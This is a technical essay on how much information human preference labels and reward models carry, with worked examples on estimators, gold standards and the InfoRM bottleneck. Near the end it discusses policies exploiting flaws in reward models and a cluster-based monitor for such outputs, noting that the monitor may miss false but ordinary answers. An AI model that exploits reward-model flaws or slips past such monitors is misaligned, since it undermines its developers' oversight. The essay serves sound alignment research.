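In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports, which are hard to compare. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. If every pair was equally difficult, this implies a reliability of 83% and 0.34 bits per label. If instead 43% of the pairs were obvious to everyone and the experts guessed at random on the rest, the average would be 0.43 bits per label. With balanced labels and independent judges,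 the average must lie between 0.34 and 0.43 bits.

The upper figure equals Fleiss' κ, a standard measure of agreement on which chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. It was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts, so labels about the arts probably carried less information. Even these figures may be too high, because a mistake that all the experts share raises agreement without adding information about the objective.

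Under the same assumptions, a perfect model, meaning one that always chose the output most experts would prefer, would match a single expert's label between 71.4% and 83% of the time. The paper treats the bottom of this range as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, but the limit could be higher because two noisy experts can agree with each other less often than either agrees with a perfect model. The paper's own system reached 65.7%.

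Experts may also disagree because they hold different values, not because their judgments are noisy, but asking the same person twice removes that explanation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses from an assistant that remembers its users, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases, which can't be distinguished from coin flipping. The researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response much better.

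Weak preferences can be kept and marked as weak instead of discarded, because knowing which labels are weak adds information. Suppose half the labels are 90% reliable and half are 60% reliable. If nobody knows which are which, each label carries 0.19 bits, as if all were 75% reliable. If the judges mark the strong ones, the same choices carry an average of 0.28 bits each.

### Redundant comparisons

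Labels add up to less than their separate totals when they answer overlapping questions. The information in a series of labels is the sum of what each one adds to those before it:

I(r*; L₁, …, Lₙ) = Σ I(r*; Lᵢ | L₁, …, Lᵢ₋₁).

If a second judge with 75% reliability labels the same pair, their label adds 0.14 bits to the first judge's 0.19. Ten such judges give 0.84 bits about that pair, whereas ten labels on unrelated pairs would give 1.89 bits in total. Labels on one pair can't provide more than 1 bit, because they only help determine which of two outputs is better.

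Pairs that share outputs also carry overlapping information. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Each of InstructGPT's rankings of nine outputs counted as 36 comparisons, but nine outputs have only 362,880 possible orders, so the whole ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per comparison, even if the labeler never errs. Counting comparisons therefore overstates how much information a data set contains, though repeated labels are still worth buying to be sure about a few important pairs.

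### Test results, ratings and critiques

Other kinds of feedback have different limits. A pass/fail result carries at most 1 bit, and much less if it is predictable. For example, when only 1% of programs pass, a result has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Unit tests make few random mistakes, but that does not necessarily make them a richer source than people, because the information about what the designer wants is in the tests themselves. Once the training system has the tests, running them a million times shows which programs pass but provides no further information about r*.

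A rating on a five-point scale can carry at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, over twice as much as a two-way choice. But people differ in how they use the scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected both ratings and comparisons of aesthetic quality from experts. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. An expert who gives a 1 or a 5 81% of the time can convey at most 1.81 bits per rating. If the training data don't record who gave each rating, differences between raters also become noise.

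Comparisons avoid this problem, and the experts agreed more when comparing than when rating. The rankings from their comparisons had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with the consensus, against 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. This doesn't show that a comparison carries more bits, because the maximum for a rating may be high enough to make up for its extra noise. It is also unclear which gives more information per minute of an expert's time.

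Written critiques can carry by far the most information. A critique that takes 500 bits to encode could in principle carry as much as 500 perfect comparisons. Many of those bits will reflect the writer's phrasing, or facts about the output that the model could have worked out itself. But a critique can also give a reason that applies to many other outputs, such as "the dose is right but the warning is missing". Whether any of this information is kept depends on the training method. If the developers reduce each critique to a score out of five, at most 2.32 bits per critique remain.

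### Whether more labels always help

Cao argues that adding labels can't push the error below a certain floor. The proof imagines M possible targets, meaning things a person might want, each of which calls for a different action. One is chosen at random, and the system has to guess it from feedback. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem that turns missing information into a minimum rate of error, gives in the simplest case

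error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M,

where C is the channel's capacity in bits. With 1,024 targets and 1 bit of capacity, the system must be wrong at least 80% of the time. The number of labels, m, appears nowhere in the formula.

It is missing because each new example in Cao's model has a new target, and the system sees only one piece of feedback about it. This describes a user with an unusual request that earlier users' labels don't help to interpret, rather than a fixed objective behind the whole data set. Ten error-free labels on well-chosen questions could identify one fixed target out of 1,024, and Cao's upper bound allows the total information to grow as m times the capacity. So the conclusion that more labels can't help holds for needs that change with every request and for anything the labelers can't perceive, but not in general.

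Cao also divides what a model learns from its data into information about people's values and a remainder, which reflects accidents of the sample and habits of the raters. Once the information about values has reached its limit, the model can improve its fit only by learning more of the remainder. Cao suggests that this may help to explain sycophancy, since raters who like agreement reward it, but does not test the idea experimentally.

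### Choosing questions for their information

If labels are scarce, it makes sense to ask the questions whose answers would reveal the most. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to inverse reward design, which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what they want rather than as the objective itself.

In their example, Alice designs an agent to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the best flight on its training list, a $7 nonstop. The agent never chose an overnight flight during training, so she forgot to penalise them, and it buys one from the next list. Her reward shows which flight she likes best but not how she ranks the others. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would make the agent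 pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but her answer shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

The system picks the query with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r*)].

This is the formula for a single comparison, where the average is over the system's current beliefs about r*. Without the second term, the system would favour questions that Alice answers at random, because their answers are the hardest to predict.

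Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing flights and on navigating a small grid, with a computer program playing the designer. In the main tests, the true reward was one of a million candidates, so identifying it took 19.9 bits. The answer to a five-option query carries at most 2.32 bits, so no method could have been sure of identifying the true reward in fewer than nine queries, and the tests allowed 20. They measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the system's beliefs, in 100 new environments. Well-chosen queries led to much lower regret than random queries or ordinary inverse reward design. Building each query one option at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries.

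In another test, the true reward depended on interactions between features, but one version of the system considered only rewards without them. It became confident by ruling out most of its candidates, but it performed badly because the true objective had never been among them. Expected information gain is measured against the system's own beliefs, so it can be high even when the system is learning the wrong thing. The simulated designer also made mistakes in exactly the way the system assumed, which real people might not. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needed testing with users.

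Well-chosen questions bring each answer closer to the maximum information it can carry, but they don't raise that maximum. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to ask questions while the agent acts, so that the designer would need to answer only the ones that come up, instead of specifying a reward for every situation in advance.

### What pretraining adds

The main objection to applying these limits to a reward model is that it usually starts as a language model, so the labels aren't its only source of information about what people want. Write θ for the pretrained model. If the reward model depends on r* only through θ and the labels, then

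I(r*; r̂) ≤ I(r*; θ) + I(r*; L | θ).

The first term doesn't depend on the number of labels and could be very large, so the objection is right that the labels don't limit the total information a reward model has about the objective. They limit only the information it can gain after pretraining, because n two-way labels add at most n bits. If pretraining left 10,000 bits of the objective unknown, supplying them would take at least 53,000 labels that carry 0.19 bits each.

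Some evidence suggests that the remainder can be small for ordinary tasks. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) examines the claim that language models learn most of what they know in pretraining and that later training merely brings it out. The paper defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and measures how much access to a pretrained model shortens that program. For models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, it reports programs as short as 151 kilobytes that performed strongly on some of the tasks tested (mathematics, translation and following instructions).

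A short message can evidently elicit complicated behaviour that a model has already learned. Still, 151 kilobytes is 1.2 million bits, over 60 times what the 100,000 labels in the earlier example could carry. Shorter programs may exist, since the minimum length can't be computed and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found only upper bounds. Their tasks also came with scoring rules. The experiments don't show that a pretrained model contains a particular designer's objective, or that a few labels would be enough to identify it.

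Pretraining can also give a reward model values that the designer doesn't want. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, and the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships.

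To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With a third starting point, Alibaba's Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000.

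If both models were trained for the same designer, at least one was wrong wherever they ranked the same two answers differently. Some of what they learned in pretraining was therefore not information about that designer's objective, and training on the labels had to correct it as well as supply what was missing. A general set of comparisons presumably contains few that bear on freedom and love, so most of its information is about other things. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between two publicly available reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, the training method for those models is designed to preserve part of the original language model, which may have helped the bias survive.

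## Estimating the measure for a reward model

The number of bits in the preference data sets an upper bound on the information the labels can add to a reward model. To find how much information the finished model's scores carry, a developer has to measure it on actual outputs. This is an ordinary statistical problem except that nobody can observe r*, so the usual substitute is a gold standard G, meaning a more trusted evaluator such as a panel of experts. The developer can then estimate I(G; r̂ | X), the number of bits the score carries about the gold standard's verdict once the prompt X is known.

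Nobody can measure function-level information this way, because each data point would have to be a designer's whole reward function paired with the proxy it led to, and a developer usually has only one such pair. The practical alternative is to bound the information, for example by the length of the designer's message.

### The procedure

1. Fix the reference distribution: a set of prompts, the model that answers them and its sampling settings. The result holds only for outputs drawn in this way.
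2. Sample several outputs for each prompt, since one output per prompt leaves nothing to compare. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that with more responses per prompt, a reward model's measured error becomes a better guide to how well a policy trained on it will do.
3. Score every output with the reward model and, separately, with the gold standard.
4. Estimate the mutual information within each prompt and average over prompts.
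5. Attach an interval by resampling whole prompts. Outputs for the same prompt resemble one another, so treating them all as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

Suppose a prompt asks for a program and the gold standard is a test suite. The developer samples 400 programs and sorts the reward model's scores into three bins.

| | Low score | Middle score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
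| Fails the tests | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |
| Passes the tests | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 160 | 120 | 120 | 400 |

Half the programs pass, so the uncertainty about a program's result is 1 bit before anyone looks at its score. Of the low-scoring programs 75% fail, which leaves 0.81 bits. A middle score leaves the full bit, and a high score leaves 0.65 bits because 83% of those programs pass. The average remaining uncertainty is

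0.4 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.82 bits,

so the score carries 0.18 bits about the test result. If the 400 programs are independent draws, a 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.24 bits.

Given one such estimate for each of 50 prompts, the developer can compute a 95% interval for their average by drawing 50 estimates at random with replacement, averaging them, repeating this a few thousand times, and taking the middle 95% of the averages. The interval covers only sampling error, so a biased estimator can still give a narrow interval around the wrong number. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) recommends checking for bias by repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller parts of the sample. If the estimate changes systematically with sample size, it is biased, and the trend can suggest what value it would approach with more data.

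### Differences between prompts

Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores arbitrary, and in practice scores differ widely between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, examined six reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores. The estimate for the human ratings was −1%, which is zero within estimation error.

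Pooling prompts can roughly halve the estimated mutual information if the reward model's scores include offsets that differ between prompts. Suppose that within each prompt the score and the gold rating are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5, which gives 0.21 bits of mutual information. If offsets unrelated to quality make up half of the total variance in scores, the pooled correlation falls to 0.35 and the pooled information to 0.10 bits, although the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt as well as before.

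Differences in difficulty can have the opposite effect. Suppose every answer to an easy prompt is right and gets a score of 1 from the reward model, while every answer to a hard prompt is wrong and gets 0. The score carries 1 bit about correctness when the answers are pooled but none within either prompt, so it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

Pooling is the right choice for some purposes. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the best 30% of responses across many prompts, and a score that reflects the prompt can help with this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change any within-prompt ranking, but on an earlier data set, HelpSteer, it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points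 on a scale from 0 to 4. Human ratings in that set did differ between prompts, so the subtraction removed some real information. The conditional figure is the relevant one when a reward model is used to train a policy, because the policy doesn't select its prompts.

Conditioning on the prompt requires many gold-standard ratings. Four hundred outputs for each of 50 prompts means 20,000 ratings, which is feasible for a test suite but not for most expert panels. With only four or five outputs per prompt, a developer can subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the ratings, pool what remains, and convert the correlation to bits with the Gaussian formula. This assumes that the relationship between scores and ratings has the same shape for every prompt. If the reward model ranks outputs correctly for one prompt and in reverse for another, the two correlations can cancel when pooled.

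### Binned counts

The worked example used the simplest estimator, which sorts the values into bins and puts the observed frequencies into the definition of mutual information. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, point out that this estimator has two systematic errors, one of which comes from the bins. By the data-processing inequality, merging nearby scores cannot add information, so coarse bins push the estimate down.

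The other error comes from using frequencies in place of probabilities, and it generally pushes the estimate up. If the score and the gold standard are independent, the true value is 0. The estimate can't be negative, and chance patterns in the sample will almost always make it positive. With a bins for one variable and b for the other, the average excess is about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

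For the table above, this is 0.004 bits, which hardly matters. With ten bins on each side and the same 400 outputs, it is about 0.15 bits, nearly as much as the table's estimate. With only four outputs, the estimate can reach the full 2 bits even for an untrained reward model, as in the earlier example.

A developer can roughly check the estimator for bias by randomly shuffling the gold verdicts among the outputs for each prompt. This removes any real relationship between the verdicts and the proxy reward, so any mutual information still estimated is bias.

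### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and his co-authors avoid bins by measuring how closely the data points cluster. Each output becomes a point whose coordinates are its score and its gold value. For each point, find the k-th nearest other point, taking the distance between two points as the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps. Then count the points whose scores lie within that distance, n_x, and the points whose gold values do, n_y. The estimate is

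Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)],

in nats, where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

Rough arithmetic shows why this works. With k = 1 and 10,000 points scattered evenly over a square, score and gold value are unrelated. A typical point's nearest neighbour is about a hundredth of the square's width away, so each count is around 100 and the estimate is roughly ln 10,000 − 2 ln 100 = 0. If score and gold value are related, the points lie closer together and the counts are smaller. Counts of around 50 would give ln 10,000 − 2 ln 50 = 1.39 nats, or 2 bits.

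The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant around each point. Where it isn't, the estimate has a systematic error, which typically shrinks in proportion to k/N. In simulations by Kraskov and colleagues, the error vanished whenever the variables were independent, though they had no proof that it always does. This is an advantage over binned counts when the reward model is weak, because binned counts would give a positive estimate even if the true mutual information were zero.

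Gold standards often use verdicts such as pass or fail, which produce many ties, and the basic method doesn't handle ties well. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes a version for this case. This version finds each point's neighbours only among points with the same verdict, then counts the points with any verdict that lie within the same distance.

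Nearest-neighbour estimators also exist for conditional mutual information. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) gives one for mixtures of categories and continuous numbers, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists software for several. These estimators usually look for points that are also close in the conditioning variable. That makes sense for a variable such as temperature, but there is no obvious measure of distance between prompts that would put prompts with similar arbitrary offsets close together. It is safer to treat the prompt as a label and search only among points with the same prompt.

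### Neural estimators

Neural estimators train a network, called a critic, to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. A matched pair is a score and a gold value from the same output, and a mismatched pair combines values from two different outputs. The better the critic can do, the more information the variables must share. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) uses the bound

I ≥ E[T(matched)] − ln E[e^T(mismatched)],

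where T is the number the critic gives a pair. The bound holds for exact averages. On a finite sample the critic can fit accidents and overshoot the true value, so a careful user evaluates it on outputs that it didn't train on.

InfoNCE turns the task into multiple choice. The critic gets one score and K gold values, of which one belongs to the same output. If T₁ is its number for the correct match, the estimate is the average of

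ln [ e^(T₁) / ((e^(T₁) + … + e^(T_K)) / K) ].

The correct match is one of the K terms in the sum, so the ratio can't exceed K. The InfoNCE estimate therefore can't exceed log₂ K bits, even when the true mutual information is higher. K is normally the batch size, so a batch of 64 gives a ceiling of 6 bits. But InfoNCE estimates vary less than MINE's, as *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes.

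The ceiling is less of a problem for reward models than it may seem, because even a correlation of 0.9 with the gold standard gives only 1.2 bits in the Gaussian case. But the mismatched values have to come from the same prompt, because otherwise the critic can match values just by identifying their prompts. K is then the number of outputs per prompt, so with four outputs the ceiling falls to 2 bits.

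Two recent benchmarks tested estimators on data with known mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) compared neural estimators on Gaussian data, images and text at 2 to 10 bits, with batches of 64. Its corrected version of InfoNCE gave the estimates closest to the true values. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of cases and found that no estimator was best in all of them. With few dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than MINE and InfoNCE and took much less computation, but they were too slow to finish on raw images.

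A reward-model score and a gold rating are each a single number, which is the easiest case for estimating mutual information, so a nearest-neighbour estimate is a sensible default. Neural methods become useful when the gold standard is something like a written critique, though Foresti and colleagues found that compressing the data first greatly improved the neural estimates.

Their results also show why a developer should test an estimator on artificial data first. In a test on compressed images, the Kraskov method was wrong by at most 0.01, while another nearest-neighbour method was as wrong as if it had returned 0 every time. High mutual information is hard to estimate with any method. For Gaussian variables, an error of 0.01 in the correlation changes the estimate by about 0.01 bits at a correlation of 0.5, but by about 0.07 bits at 0.9.

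### The log N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no cleverer estimator can escape a limit of this kind. Consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. Then, for N of at least 50, the number it returns will be at most

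2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%, even if the true value is far higher.

No method can safely guarantee more than about 2 ln N + 4.6 nats of mutual information from N samples, for a reason related to the birthday problem. If all N samples are different, they might come from a source with unlimited variety, but a list of about 100 × N² equally likely items would also seldom produce a repeat. We can't rule out such a list from the sample. Its entropy is about 2 ln N + 4.6 nats, and mutual information can't exceed entropy.

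With 10,000 samples the limit is about 34 bits, far more than a single score is likely to carry about an output's value. A developer who measures output-level information will therefore have problems with bias and noise long before this theorem matters. But the theorem makes measuring function-level information infeasible in practice, because guaranteeing a million bits would take a number of samples about 150,000 digits long, and each sample would have to be a different designer.

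The theorem does not rule out methods that assume something about the distribution or that give an estimate with no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest a method of the second kind, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts them. They also found a mistake in the MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate. MINE's formula averages exponentials over mismatched pairs, and a few very rare pairs can dominate that average without appearing in the sample.

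Rare outputs cause trouble at the output level too. If a kind of output has probability 1/N or less, a sample of N outputs contains none of that kind at least a quarter of the time. At exactly 1/N, the chance is about 37% for large samples. So if one output in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, a developer who checks 10,000 outputs has more than a one in three chance of seeing no such output.

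Finding a rare error in the proxy would barely change the estimate. A pass/fail proxy that is always right carries 1 bit of information about the true objective when passes and failures are equally common. If it is instead wrong on one output in 10,000, the information falls to 0.9985 bits. The measure weights outputs by their probability under the reference distribution, but a policy that optimises the proxy may produce the rare ones far more often.

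### Converting pairwise accuracy to bits

Most evaluations of reward models report pairwise accuracy, or ranking accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that this is partly because it needs only preference labels, not access to the true reward. Accuracy converts to bits quite easily. Show each pair in random order, so that either output is equally likely to be the better one. If the reward model picks the gold standard's choice with probability p, its picks carry at least

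1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

about that choice. This is the formula for the bits in a noisy label, applied to the reward model in place of the judge. It is a minimum because it ignores the gaps between scores, which can show which picks are reliable, much as judges' marks of strong and weak preferences do.

These are bits about which of two outputs is better. Estimating the bits about a single output's value requires inverting the earlier Gaussian formula. An accuracy of p corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)), which then converts to mutual information.

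| Pairwise accuracy | Bits about which output is better (at least) | Bits about one output's value (Gaussian case) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.69 |

The last column is valid only if both answers in each pair are drawn at random from the reference distribution for the same prompt. If a benchmark pairs good answers with deliberately bad ones, the accuracy will be too high for this purpose. Comparing answers to different prompts has a similar effect, because rewards differ more on average across prompts than within them (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024). *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise warns that including search engines of very different quality can raise an AI judge's correlation with human assessors, even if the judge can't tell the best engines apart.

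### What can serve as a gold standard

These estimates measure information about G, so their value depends on how trustworthy G is. In a post on the mathematics of optimising a proxy, OpenAI assumes access to the true objective and sets aside the problem that human preferences can fail to measure it. Someone evaluating a real reward model has to choose a gold standard and accept that it is imperfect.

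Researchers probably most often use a synthetic stand-in for the true objective. They train a large reward model to fill that role, then train smaller proxies on its labels. The large model can label any number of outputs, including strange ones that appear late in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) built such a model for creative writing, starting from one with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. One of their proxies, with 4 billion parameters, reached 83.2% agreement with the large model.

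That proxy's choices carry at least 0.35 bits about the gold model's choice, but how much they carry about the votes depends on whether the two models err on the same pairs. If they err independently, the proxy matches the votes on 69% of pairs, which is 0.11 bits. Independence is doubtful, because Raychev and colleagues built both models from the same family and trained the proxy on the gold model's verdicts. Without that assumption, the match rate could be anywhere from 62% to 96%, provided both agreement rates describe the same pairs. Reddit votes are also only a loose measure of writing quality.

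Expert relabelling is closer to what people care about, but it costs more and is noisy. Random noise makes a reward model look worse than it is, but repeated ratings make it possible to correct for this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of HelpSteer2's ratings, which average three raters, at 0.73, meaning that 73% of the variance isn't random noise. Dividing the squared correlation by the reliability corrects for the noise, which raises a measured correlation of 0.5 to 0.59 and the mutual information from 0.21 to 0.30 bits. Mistakes that all the experts share can't be corrected this way.

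An AI judge is cheaper, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) accepts either an AI judge or human feedback as an approximation to the gold reward outside synthetic experiments. But AI judges can be badly wrong. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), a judge that couldn't see the original news articles gave an average score of 0.12 to summaries written by people and 0.78 to summaries that invented a conspiracy theory. When shown the articles, it still scored the conspiracy summaries higher, at 0.70 against 0.23. Mutual information can't reveal this error, because it stays the same when the judge's scores are reversed.

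Checkable tasks, such as programs with tests or questions with known answers, avoid most of the noise, but they check only part of what the designer wants. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) audited 256 runs of a commercial AI search service, all of which had passed its automatic check of the final answer. In 23 runs the answer had no valid citation, and in 85 the cited sources weren't independent. Only 85 runs met every standard for the use of evidence. Because the verdict was the same for all 256 runs, it carried 0 bits of information about evidence quality within that sample.

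For tasks where correctness is almost all that matters, a good test suite is the best of these options. For other tasks, a small set of careful expert labels seems more informative than a large set from a synthetic gold model. Synthetic gold models are better suited to studying how optimisation goes wrong than to certifying a particular reward model.

### When the gold standard gives an upper bound

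It would help if information about G at least set a limit on information about r*. At the function level it does, provided the proxy learned about the objective only through the gold standard. The chain is then r* → G → r̂, with the gold standard in the place of the designer's message in the argument by Marklund and colleagues, and the data-processing inequality gives

I(r*; r̂) ≤ I(G; r̂).

A second route from the objective to the proxy, such as pretraining, breaks this bound.

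The bound fails more easily for single outputs. Suppose the gold standard is a judge who is right 80% of the time, with random errors, and a reward model trained on thousands of the judge's labels is right 90% of the time because the errors average out. The two agree on 74% of outputs. If correct and incorrect outputs are equally common, the score carries 0.17 bits about the judge's verdict and 0.53 bits about the truth. Although the reward model learned only from this judge, the labels on other outputs gave it information about whether this output is correct that doesn't depend on the judge's verdict on it.

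Shared errors cause a different problem. Suppose the gold standard and the proxy both approve any answer that sounds confident, and this makes each of them right 60% of the time. They always agree, so the estimate is a full bit, but the proxy carries only 0.03 bits about the truth. The bound still holds but is useless. In principle, a shared source of error can also break the bound if it lets the proxy detect and correct the gold standard's mistakes.

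A reward model fine-tuned from a language model on human labels probably has both problems when the gold standard is more human labels. The estimate may then overstate or understate the information about r*, and the data can't be used to tell which. It is safer to report the estimate as bits about a named gold standard on a named reference distribution.

### Published measurements

No published study appears to report the mutual information between a deployed reward model's output and the true objective. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead uses the mutual information between a reward model's internal representation and the preference labels, and *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) proves a theorem about the information that rule-based labels carry about a hidden true preference. Studies that compare proxy scores with gold scores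 tend to report correlations, as *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) does.

The nearest substitute is to convert a published accuracy into bits. For example, InstructGPT's reward model predicts the choices of held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy, so it provides at least 0.11 bits of information about each choice.

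## Mutual information inside reward-model training and monitoring

Reward-model researchers usually use mutual information in a training objective or as the theory behind a warning signal. The two variables it relates differ between methods.

### The information bottleneck

A response contains far more information than a reward model needs. Its length or layout may correlate with labelers' choices without being what they cared about, and a reward model that relies on such features can fail once a policy produces unusual responses. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to filter them out with an information bottleneck. They put a compressed internal code S between the input X (a prompt with two responses) and the label Y, which records the response the labeler chose. Training maximises

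I(S;Y) − β · I(X;S | Y).

The first term is the information the code carries about the label. The second is the information the code carries about the text beyond what the label provides, and β sets the penalty on it.

Suppose a code records which of two responses is more accurate and which is longer, each an independent fair coin flip, and labelers always choose the accurate one. The code carries 1 bit of information about the label and 1 bit of surplus, so it scores 1 − β, while a code that records only accuracy scores 1.

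Nobody can compute either term exactly for long texts, so InfoRM uses a bound for each. For I(S;Y), a small network turns the code into a reward, and the bound is H(Y) minus the average Bradley–Terry loss. With balanced labels, H(Y) is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. An average loss of 0.5 nats on new comparisons therefore guarantees that the code carries at least 0.28 bits of information about each label.

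For the surplus, InfoRM adds noise to the code. The encoder gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in every dimension of the code, and the code is a random draw from that distribution. The penalty is the KL divergence from this distribution to a standard bell curve, which in each dimension is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

If every response has μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero, but the code is pure noise. A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. Averaged over responses, the penalty is an upper bound on I(X;S), and I(X;S) is never smaller than the conditional term. Encoding differences between responses therefore raises the penalty, and is worthwhile only if it helps predict the labels.

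### Results with the bottleneck

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The gold model labelled about 20,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxies of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on those labels. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, which left each label with at most 0.19 bits of information about the gold model's original label.

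When a policy optimised a standard reward model, the proxy score kept rising but the gold score eventually fell, and the flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. Adding a KL penalty also made the standard reward model more stable, but a coefficient above 0.001 reduced the final gold score. The labels were flipped at random, so nothing in the text could predict which ones were wrong, and the simulation doesn't test judges' systematic errors.

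The team then trained on human comparisons from Anthropic and used GPT-4 to judge the resulting policies. On prompts about helpfulness, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of its comparisons with a policy trained on a standard reward model and lost 12.0%. When the standard policy was trained with a KL penalty, InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. On AlpacaFarm prompts, InfoRM had almost no advantage over WARM, a method that averages the parameters of several reward models, winning 30.3% and losing 29.2%.

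The standard reward model and InfoRM were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the helpfulness data, at 73.6% and 73.7%. Both figures imply at least 0.17 bits of information about each choice. By this measure, the proxies carried the same amount of information on familiar text, but optimising them led to quite different policies. InfoRM had a clearer advantage on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where its accuracy was 46.9% against the standard model's 40.6%. The benefit of the bottleneck therefore seems to be in how the proxy scores unfamiliar text, so an estimate on the original distribution would miss it.

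Too much compression removes useful information. On harmlessness prompts, the trained policy beat the starting model in 75.8% of comparisons (excluding ties) at β = 0.1, but in only 54.6% at β = 2.

### Outliers as a warning

InfoRM's codes can also serve as a monitor. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic, and found that most of these had codes far from those of the supervised model's responses. Their Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this separation. It groups the policy's responses into clusters by code, finds the distance dᵢ from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the supervised model, and weights it by the number of responses in the cluster, |Cᵢ|:

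CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ.

For example, 100 responses in one cluster at a distance of 0.1 give an index of 10. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 59.

In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. They found the same link between sudden jumps and outliers on 16 datasets. The index also works for policies trained on other reward models, but it has to be computed from InfoRM's codes, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal states weren't reliably bad responses.

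CSI is a distance, not an amount of information, and it measures how unusual a response is. It might also rise if a policy found a better way to answer, and it might not detect answers that were false but otherwise ordinary. The instructions to GPT-4 didn't mention falsehood either.

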